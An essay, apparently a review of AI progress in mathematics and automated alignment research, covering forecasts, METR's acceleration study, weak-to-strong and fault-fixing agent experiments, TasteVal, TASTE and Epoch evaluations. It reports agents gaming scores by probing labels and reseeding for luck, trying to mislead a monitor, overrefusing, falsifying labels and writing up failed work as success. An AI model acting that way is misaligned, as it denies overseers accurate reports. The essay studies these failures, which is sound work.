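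Fixing the list of problems in advance avoids some of this bias, because everyone can see the failures. In February 2026, the First Proof project published ten questions whose answers its eleven mathematicians had found but not yet published. Daniel Litt, quoted by Bessis, estimated that all the attempts together solved between six and eight. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians graded a second round in June, in which four AI systems together received passing grades on seven of the ten problems. These totals combine several systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao would like to have AI try thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically.

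Recent cases look worse than they should because mathematicians need time to understand a proof and use its ideas. The four-colour proof was 20 years old when Robertson and colleagues used its strategy for a much faster colouring method, and 50 when another team reached the best possible speed. Comparing results at the same age is fairer. Mathematicians had shortened the unit-distance proof and reused its ideas within two weeks of OpenAI announcing it, so the Riemann proof is taking longer to absorb, but that doesn't show whether it will remain unexplained, as the four-colour theorem has.

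Most of the older cases also involve fixed programs, such as SAT solvers, which can show that no colouring exists but can't be asked for the idea behind the proof. Researchers can ask a language model to look for a shorter argument, and ChatGPT simplified the rule for doubly saturated graphs. CMS Notes' *Collaboration With Our New Robot Overlords* contrasts Appel and Haken's search through cases with a recent AI proof that is direct and readable for anyone with the background. The older record may therefore understate how much machines now help with understanding.

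It may also understate the noise. Pixton finds language models good at catching simple mistakes but poor at explaining. Their summaries of papers tend to be either full of unimportant details or so short that they are wrong. He once spent several days trying to repair three lemmas in a model's proof before replacing them with his own argument. The model's only useful contribution was a small observation in the first step. A wrong number from a program usually fails a test quickly, but a plausible false proof can take up days of an expert's time.

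### How past forecasts have done

During the first round of First Proof, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that three months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a result that Gowers judged worthy of the strongest journals. The Navier–Stokes proof came seven months after the Scientific American article, and the Riemann proof came nine months after it.

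The article was fair about the models of February. Litt had looked at many of the First Proof submissions and found them largely bogus, and no language model had yet produced a proof that would have caused much excitement if a person had written it. In early March, Avigad (2026) wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that AI could prove research-level theorems. This was also true, because such theorems are usually much easier than major open problems. The mistake was to infer from the models' current results that they had a long way to go. The First Proof scores would not have revealed this mistake, because they were about the same in June as in February, although the second set of problems may have been harder.

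Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Progress towards most of their milestones largely stalled until the 2010s, Michael Harris writes in Boston Review. Later forecasts were more often too cautious:

- In 2000 Alain Connes said that the Millennium Prize Problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", Gamburd recalls. AI systems have since settled two of the seven.
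- He (2024), in *The AI Mathematician*, labelled as "over-optimistic" a forecast by Christian Szegedy that machines would be better than people at proving theorems by 2030. It now looks much more plausible.
- In November 2025 Yang-Hui He imagined mathematicians digesting machine proofs "perhaps one day in the far future". Many were doing so within a year.
- Bessis described a "nuclear scenario" in which, a year later, an AI company would produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with two million lines. He didn't expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof came sooner than in his scenario and was more than eight times as long.

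Kevin Buzzard, in *Will computers prove theorems?*, guessed that in ten years machines still wouldn't be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis at the press of a button. Strictly, he may still be right. The August attempt was close to pressing a button, since a member of Anthropic's staff who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but it failed. Alpöge chose the direction for the attempt that succeeded.

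An August essay on Schneier on Security noted that no AI result had yet required an extensive new theory, and suggested that such work would come "sooner rather than later". That prediction is harder to judge, because the Riemann proof combines known ideas in a new way and people don't yet understand it well enough to say whether this amounts to a new theory.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero test

Peter Sarnak's test requires a machine to settle Ramanujan's conjecture from its statement alone. It began when his former doctoral student Jacob Tsimerman asked what an AI would have to do for Sarnak to take it seriously. Sarnak first presented the test in a January 2025 lecture and published it in August 2026. He named it after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself.

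The conjecture itself is elementary to state. If you multiply out

q(1 − q)^24 (1 − q²)^24 (1 − q³)^24 …

you get q − 24q² + 252q³ − …, and τ(n) is the coefficient of qⁿ. Ramanujan conjectured that |τ(p)| is at most 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. For p = 2 the coefficient has size 24 and the limit is about 90.5. For p = 3 they are 252 and about 842. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s using deep theories of algebraic geometry that have no obvious connection with multiplying out brackets.

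Sarnak predicts that a theorem prover would fail here and on most other theorems whose known proofs rely on such theories. Gamburd quotes him as expecting provers to produce only "the elementary statistical derivatives of the theories", much as the chess program Stockfish extends what people know about chess.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that Sarnak's article reports no attempt to run the test, so his prediction is still untested. The test would be difficult to run because today's language models have learned from mathematical writing that includes work on Ramanujan's conjecture. Researchers would need to train a system without that work.

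The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both built on human theories, as Sarnak expected machine proofs to do. But "elementary" poorly describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sarnak also said that if his prediction failed, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why. They are now in that position with the Riemann hypothesis, even though Claude had access to the theories that his test would withhold. The test may measure whether a machine can do without human concepts, but it can't be used to predict when mathematicians will have proofs they don't understand.

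### Are people making discoveries faster?

Counting discoveries in whole fields is one way to avoid focusing on famous cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in August 2026. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change in pace from about January. They reported a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation.

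The vulnerability figures are the most striking. The third column of numbers is each project's full-year total, projected from its pace so far, divided by its 2025 total.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 | 18 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 37 |
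| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 26 |

Finding more vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily prevent much more harm. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities marked as found by AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%. The gap may partly close later, since attackers can take years to use a vulnerability.

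Cunningham and Rush checked five lists of open mathematical problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture. The other two came from Ben Green's list of 100 problems, counting one for which people solved the half that asks for a non-sofic group. Mathematicians had previously solved just under two of Green's problems a year. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month to the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked across all subjects in June and found only weak evidence of faster growth outside AI. The larger Erdős list seemed to show an acceleration, but METR had to use the date of a cited paper to guess when each problem was solved, which Thomas Bloom warns against.

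For optimisation, METR followed seven long-running records, including the speed of training small neural networks and the strength of the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate hasn't changed recently. The best exponent for multiplying large matrices has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, and people found every improvement. AI did help speed up neural network training. A system from the company Hiverge cut one record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but improvements of that size had happened before.

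METR classes the study, published in its *Notes*, as rough work. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks. They also counted only public discoveries. They suggest that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities than on other discoveries, that models may suit some fields better, that companies may keep some advances secret, and that some fields may have better records.

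Automatic checking doesn't explain why vulnerabilities differ from optimisation, since anyone can check an optimisation by timing the program. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each generation of models quickly picks the improvements within its reach, then runs into diminishing returns until a stronger model arrives. The paper puts that initial jump at about a month of professional work, as of March. Old software may contain thousands of vulnerabilities that nobody has looked for, while people have been improving Stockfish for years. METR (2026) had similarly cautioned in July that agents might do well on toy problems without improving highly optimised algorithms. The same caution applies to alignment experiments with an automatic score.

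The mathematical finding now looks too cautious. In August, METR set aside the Millennium Prize Problems because mathematicians had solved only one in 26 years, too few to show a trend. AI systems then settled two within eleven weeks. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, is also on David Hilbert's 1900 list, where METR had found no solutions attributed to AI.

In contrast, one forecast that METR quotes overestimated progress. Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that at least a million problems would be solved by the end of the year, and that hardly any of today's questions would remain. OpenAI's October release contained several hundred proofs, so reaching a million in time is very unlikely.

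The evidence on optimisation has changed less. The October results on 3SUM and shortest paths lowered two exponents only slightly, and neither problem was among METR's seven records. METR's records also can't show how much AI companies have privately improved their own training methods.

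## Generating alignment research with AI where results can be scored

AI companies have published some of their attempts to automate research, including two by Anthropic in 2026 on alignment. In both, AI agents thought of ways to train a small model, tested them and received a score for each one, much as AlphaEvolve does for each program it writes.

Using AI to generate alignment research works for problems where people already have a test. To measure sycophancy, for example, researchers can have a user insist on a wrong answer and count how often the model agrees. They can't write a test for a fault that nobody has noticed. It is also hard to test whether a model has information it isn't reporting, because nobody has the right answers to compare with.

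Scores in alignment research are less reliable than those in mathematics. Anyone can verify conclusively that FunSearch's 512 points form a cap set. A benchmark only samples a model's behaviour, and another model often grades it. The scores vary from run to run, and a model that scores well may still misbehave in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a version of this problem with two existing models. The weaker model (the teacher) labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the stronger model (the student) learns from the labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap, so it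 scores 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared people with AI agents on this problem. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which probably inflates their figure, but the best method's results on other tasks suggest much of the gain is real.

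One method that scored 0.93 relies on the principle that swapping the order of two replies shouldn't change which one the student rates higher. If the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, it should still give A 70% when A comes second. Without using any labels, the method adjusted the student until its answers were confident and didn't depend on the order. Another method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them.

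These ideas pass the test of having a short explanation. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. Understanding and checking the ideas took them far less time than thinking of them would have.

It is less clear whether the methods can be reused on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers. On judging computer code it scored 0.47, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. A researcher who knew this could predict where else the method would fail.

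The team also adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. The cause seems to have been similar, because the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. The team tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so a better one might make the method work.

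### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. It had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- For code, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the programs against tests.
- Agents worked out which language model had written each program, and which models' programs were more often correct.
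- Some trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- To discover a correct label, an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and see whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries and patched the environment, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

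The researchers had also set aside harder mathematics and coding problems to see whether methods would carry over, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. A rule such as "choose the most common answer" can work on hard problems as well as easy ones, so a held-out test detects only the tricks that stop working in the new setting. The team therefore used the chat data, which was harder to game, for the main result.

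### Ten faults in small models

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They chose faults that people can already measure. A later version is more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

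For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and checked that the method followed the rules. The method then had about 30 minutes to train the faulty model on one GPU.

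The rules banned training on answers written by the agent or any stronger model. Otherwise the small model could have improved just by imitating a better-behaved one, which would have been weak evidence for the method. The rules also banned training on the benchmarks.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the percentage by which it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. The table shows the best results that Chen and colleagues reported.

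| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how people measure its goal | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% |
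| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each fault, the team held out another benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on these benchmarks in all ten cases, and the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Because the team used the held-out results to choose which leading methods to test further, the most independent evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one model invents new situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods did better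 than the untrained model in almost every audit.

Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third.

The methods also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. A score could fall by roughly 11 points or more before a method failed, so the check would catch a collapse but not a moderate loss. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

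### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher described a method but couldn't see its results or revise it. The agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The study shows that a large automated search can beat an untested first idea, but not that the agents have better ideas than researchers who can run experiments.

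In August, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Five agents that each started from a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks were working along similar lines after about 20 attempts. But in April, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point had helped, because agents without one soon settled on the same few ideas.

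### What the winning methods taught people

Most of the methods were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following earlier work. For deception, the best agent and the best human proposed the same central idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Other researchers had already tried this for sycophancy on the same model the agents were training.

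The agent added a useful refinement by having the model continue two texts that were identical except that one gave the capital of Australia as Sydney and the other as Canberra. The model had to correct the first and accept the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting every text. The refinement is easy to explain and might be useful elsewhere, but it is a small addition to a known idea.

The most general lesson comes from a follow-up on sycophancy, in which the team restricted what the agents could use.

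| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on published text | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the probabilities that another copy of itself assigns to each possible next word, instead of learning to reproduce a particular answer as in ordinary fine-tuning. The copy can be given, for example, the question without the user's mistaken belief. The unrestricted agents usually improved the copy before training the model to match it, by shifting the copy's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy.

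So the kind of training mattered much more than the data. This finding could help someone choose a method for a new problem, which makes it the closest thing to insight in the study. But it comes from one fault in one model, with a single run for each restriction, and the team didn't check these methods on the held-out benchmark.

Other results look more like score increases. For two faults, the team audited methods from different places in the ranking. Petri's judge rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

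| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking made the models much safer, but those at the top did little or no better. On deception, the top method was no better than the middle one. The team tested only four methods for each fault, so it can't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

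Requiring novelty didn't reliably help. In one experiment, agents could test only ideas that a judging model found surprising. The resulting method for reducing power seeking produced a model that was much safer in audits. The method for reducing sycophancy scored higher on the benchmarks, but the model it produced was barely better than the untrained model in audits.

### Refusals and cheating

A model can seem safer simply by refusing more requests. In a separate experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on a combined safety score, but it failed the team's checks because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 22. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too much. The team had expected that the safety score would differ from what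 people want, and had added the refusal check in advance.

The team also looked for cheating in the main study and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. The team reported no results from attempts it identified as cheating. The low rate is encouraging, but it covers only cheating the monitor could detect, and these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

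A further test was closer to how a company might use such agents. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, before it had received most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, they raised its score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were trying to raise this score, so it may exaggerate how close the two versions were in other respects.

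### Choosing which experiment to run

An agent can try 150 methods when each takes half an hour. But some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers have to choose their experiments more carefully to study those faults.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight machine-learning tasks, including at least one on making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use 40 hours of GPU time. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made it needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

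Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching a given result quickly than at getting a better one.

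To see how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 final submissions with the literature. None contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human submissions contained nothing new either. Of those, 72% combined known parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a part. The lack of new components may therefore mean that these tasks don't require much invention, rather than that AI is incapable of it.

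The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognising when an improvement might be luck. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and an alignment researcher with that habit could easily mistake noise in the scores for an improvement in safety.

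Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, which made the tasks more like most alignment research. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had known how the scoring worked. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

In another test, models had to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have reached an accuracy about halfway between that of assuming the last score will repeat and the highest that random variation allows. Correct prediction is one sign of insight, but a model can predict a score well without giving a reason for it.

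TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth studying. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this, because models have to choose between research proposals.

### Searching for a program people can read

*Brute force searching for alignment*, an older online proposal, describes how a search for high scores might lead to understanding. You choose something you don't know how to build, such as an agent that pursues a goal it can't observe directly, and design many small simulated worlds that require one. In one world, the agent has to make as many blue blocks as possible, but it sees only its immediate surroundings, and mirrors create reflections that look like blocks. An AI system searches for one short program that scores well in all the worlds. People then read the program to find out why it works, without trusting it. The proposal suggests that the same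 search, run on 100 two-player games, could discover minimax, the rule that you should choose the move whose worst outcome is best. If one move lets your opponent leave you with either 9 points or 1, and another lets them leave you with 4 or 3, minimax chooses the second because you get at least 3 points.

Reading short programs has worked in mathematics, where it revealed the symmetry in FunSearch's cap sets. But the proposal assumes that the problem has a simple idea behind it, that few tricks work only in the simulated worlds, and that the AI system doing the search is already safe to use. One reader doubted that honesty, or a willingness to accept correction, has a simple idea behind it. The April agents found several tricks that the researchers hadn't foreseen, which is a good reason to doubt the second assumption.

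The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying something similar on a theoretical problem that has a numerical score. It wants algorithms that estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs by analysing the network's weights. A very simple network might take a random number from the standard bell curve and replace it with zero if it is negative. You could estimate the average output by drawing thousands of samples, or calculate directly that it is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. ARC wants something like the direct calculation for networks with many layers.

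ARC turned this into a public contest and encouraged people to use language models. Hilton, who works at ARC, reports that the best entries in the warm-up round seemed to be variants of ARC's own published algorithm, with a trained network added to improve its estimates. Many entrants appeared to have used language models. So far, the best entries have improved the score without contributing a new idea. For the next round, ARC used deeper networks, which its own algorithms handle badly, and added a $10,000 prize for algorithmic contributions, judged on written explanations.

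### Alignment questions for theorem provers

Some alignment questions might not need a score, because a proof assistant could check the answer. In December 2024, lunatic_at_large (2024) argued in *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* that alignment theorists had two or three months to prepare for models that could write Lean proofs. After that, the hard part would be asking the right questions rather than answering them. The post also called for formal verification of theoretical results. A commenter agreed with the general argument but thought the time to prepare could be several years. Two or three months proved much too short, but models can now prove major theorems in Lean.

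Asking the right question is harder in alignment research than in number theory. Mathematicians had a precise statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it, but alignment researchers have no agreed formal definition of an honest model. A proof that relied on a poor definition would leave the same gap between what researchers specified and what they wanted as a poor benchmark does.

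None of these projects has produced an AI solution to an open problem in alignment theory. Hilton doesn't think any group working on the theory, including ARC, has exactly the right ideas yet. ARC's contest depends on a broader conjecture that methods based on a network's weights can do as well as sampling. Hilton's evidence for it is mainly examples where it appears to hold, the lack of a convincing counterexample, and philosophical arguments. As the Mertens conjecture showed, confirming examples can mislead. If ARC can state its conjecture precisely enough, a theorem-proving model could try to disprove it.

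## Checking alignment research where no proof checker applies

Once Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to read about twenty lines to confirm that it proved the right theorems. Alignment researchers can't check a claim such as "this model won't deceive its users" this way, because nobody has turned it into a formal statement about a trained network. They can prove theorems about simplified agents or test real models on samples of behaviour. Both leave a specification gap, like the one that let AlphaEvolve reach impossible scores.

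### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues published a theorem in 2017 about when a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth u to the person, but it isn't sure what u is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or wait and let the person decide.

Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

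Suppose u is either 10 or −10. The table shows the value of each choice.

| Robot's confidence that u is 10 | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 95% confidence, waiting is better only if the person makes the wrong choice less than 5% of the time. Anyone can derive this limit mathematically.

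The assumption about the robot is much harder to check. The theorem covers an agent that assigns a probability to each possible value of u and picks the option with the highest expected value for the person. Developers make a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they can't reliably tell whether it makes decisions this way. A Lean proof of the theorem wouldn't settle the question, and neither would watching whether the model lets people switch it off, because a model that had only learned to comply during tests would also let them.

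The theorem is still useful for making predictions. An agent of this kind should defer less as it becomes more confident, or as people make more mistakes. If a real model didn't follow this pattern, the theorem would be a poor description of it. If it did, that would only mildly support the description, since models that work differently inside could do the same.

### Faults a benchmark misses

A benchmark tests the real model, but only in the situations it includes. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, cites two outside evaluations of OpenAI's Astra. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. The UK AI Security Institute found that it took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the test allowed internet access.

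A fault that occurs in 0.17% of trials has an 84% chance of not appearing in 100 trials. Researchers would need about 1,760 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More trials help only if they include the kind of situation that triggers the fault. If the trigger is an ambiguous instruction and every instruction in the benchmark is clear, the fault could fail to appear even in a million trials.

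The post argues that OpenAI's safety training was "whack-a-mole", suppressing the faults people had noticed without removing their cause. Failure rates alone can't establish this, because a partly successful attempt to remove the cause would also leave some failures. Developers need to know which happened, because if training suppressed only the faults they had noticed, a better benchmark score is weak evidence about the faults they haven't.

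### Judging proposals without a score

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and they can't determine this from a benchmark of model behaviour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make such choices the way experienced safety researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions that might motivate a safety project. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Two proposals could form a test pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had rated them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which kept a few proposals from dominating.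 This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

The labels therefore rest on opinion, since nobody carried out the projects to see which were worthwhile. The human score of 77% is an estimate, based on 85 of the pairs, of how often other researchers' ratings agreed with the label. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because researchers can share a mistaken belief.

Even this much agreement took careful selection. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion, little better than chance, and 49% of the time across all ratings afterwards. Discussion helped only where a researcher was strongly confident, raising agreement from 59% to 68%, and the 68% figure comes from just 65 comparisons.

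In 17% of the disagreements, someone had simply misread the proposal. More careful reading won't resolve the 23% in which the researchers expected different experimental results, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% in which they gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and feasibility.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one did that well. Fable 5 probably wasn't only guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning. It improved by the same amount when it had to rate proposals one at a time, although that test used the same pairs.

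Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their scores on these pairs by 17 points, so part of the gap between models and people may be easy to close.

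Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on a small test of judgement about safety proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the results can't reliably rank the models. But they give little sign that this judgement improves along with other abilities.

A LessWrong commenter objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. With more time, both might do better, and the labels might change.

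Other tests of research judgement use different labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labels them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The sample is far larger, but a sound project may still not be worth doing. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gain citations, but says this is probably a flawed substitute for quality.

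In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If the same is true of alignment, people could let models design experiments well before letting them choose what to study.

### Carrying out research without a score

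Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65%.

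One failure from that round would be dangerous in alignment research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only that finding could easily have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These grades rest on one organisation's standards and a small number of tasks, but the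 models' preference for their own output is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own research.

Epoch's InnovationEval gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that they had never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

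Both models wrote up their work as a success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did very little. The evaluation covers only one paper and two models that hadn't seen it, so the percentages are weak evidence about other projects. The misleading write-ups are more worrying, because the researchers had to check every result themselves.

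Peter Kirgis and colleagues instead had AI agents' work graded by researchers who had already studied the same questions. According to MINT Research, the agents received the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. One reviewer, David Africa, called the agents' choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

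Those judges knew the questions unusually well, having worked on them for months, but they may also have favoured their own approach. The study covered only five runs on two papers. However, the failures match those in Epoch's study. In both, the agents could do the technical work but failed because of poor judgement.

### Whether people can hand over alignment research

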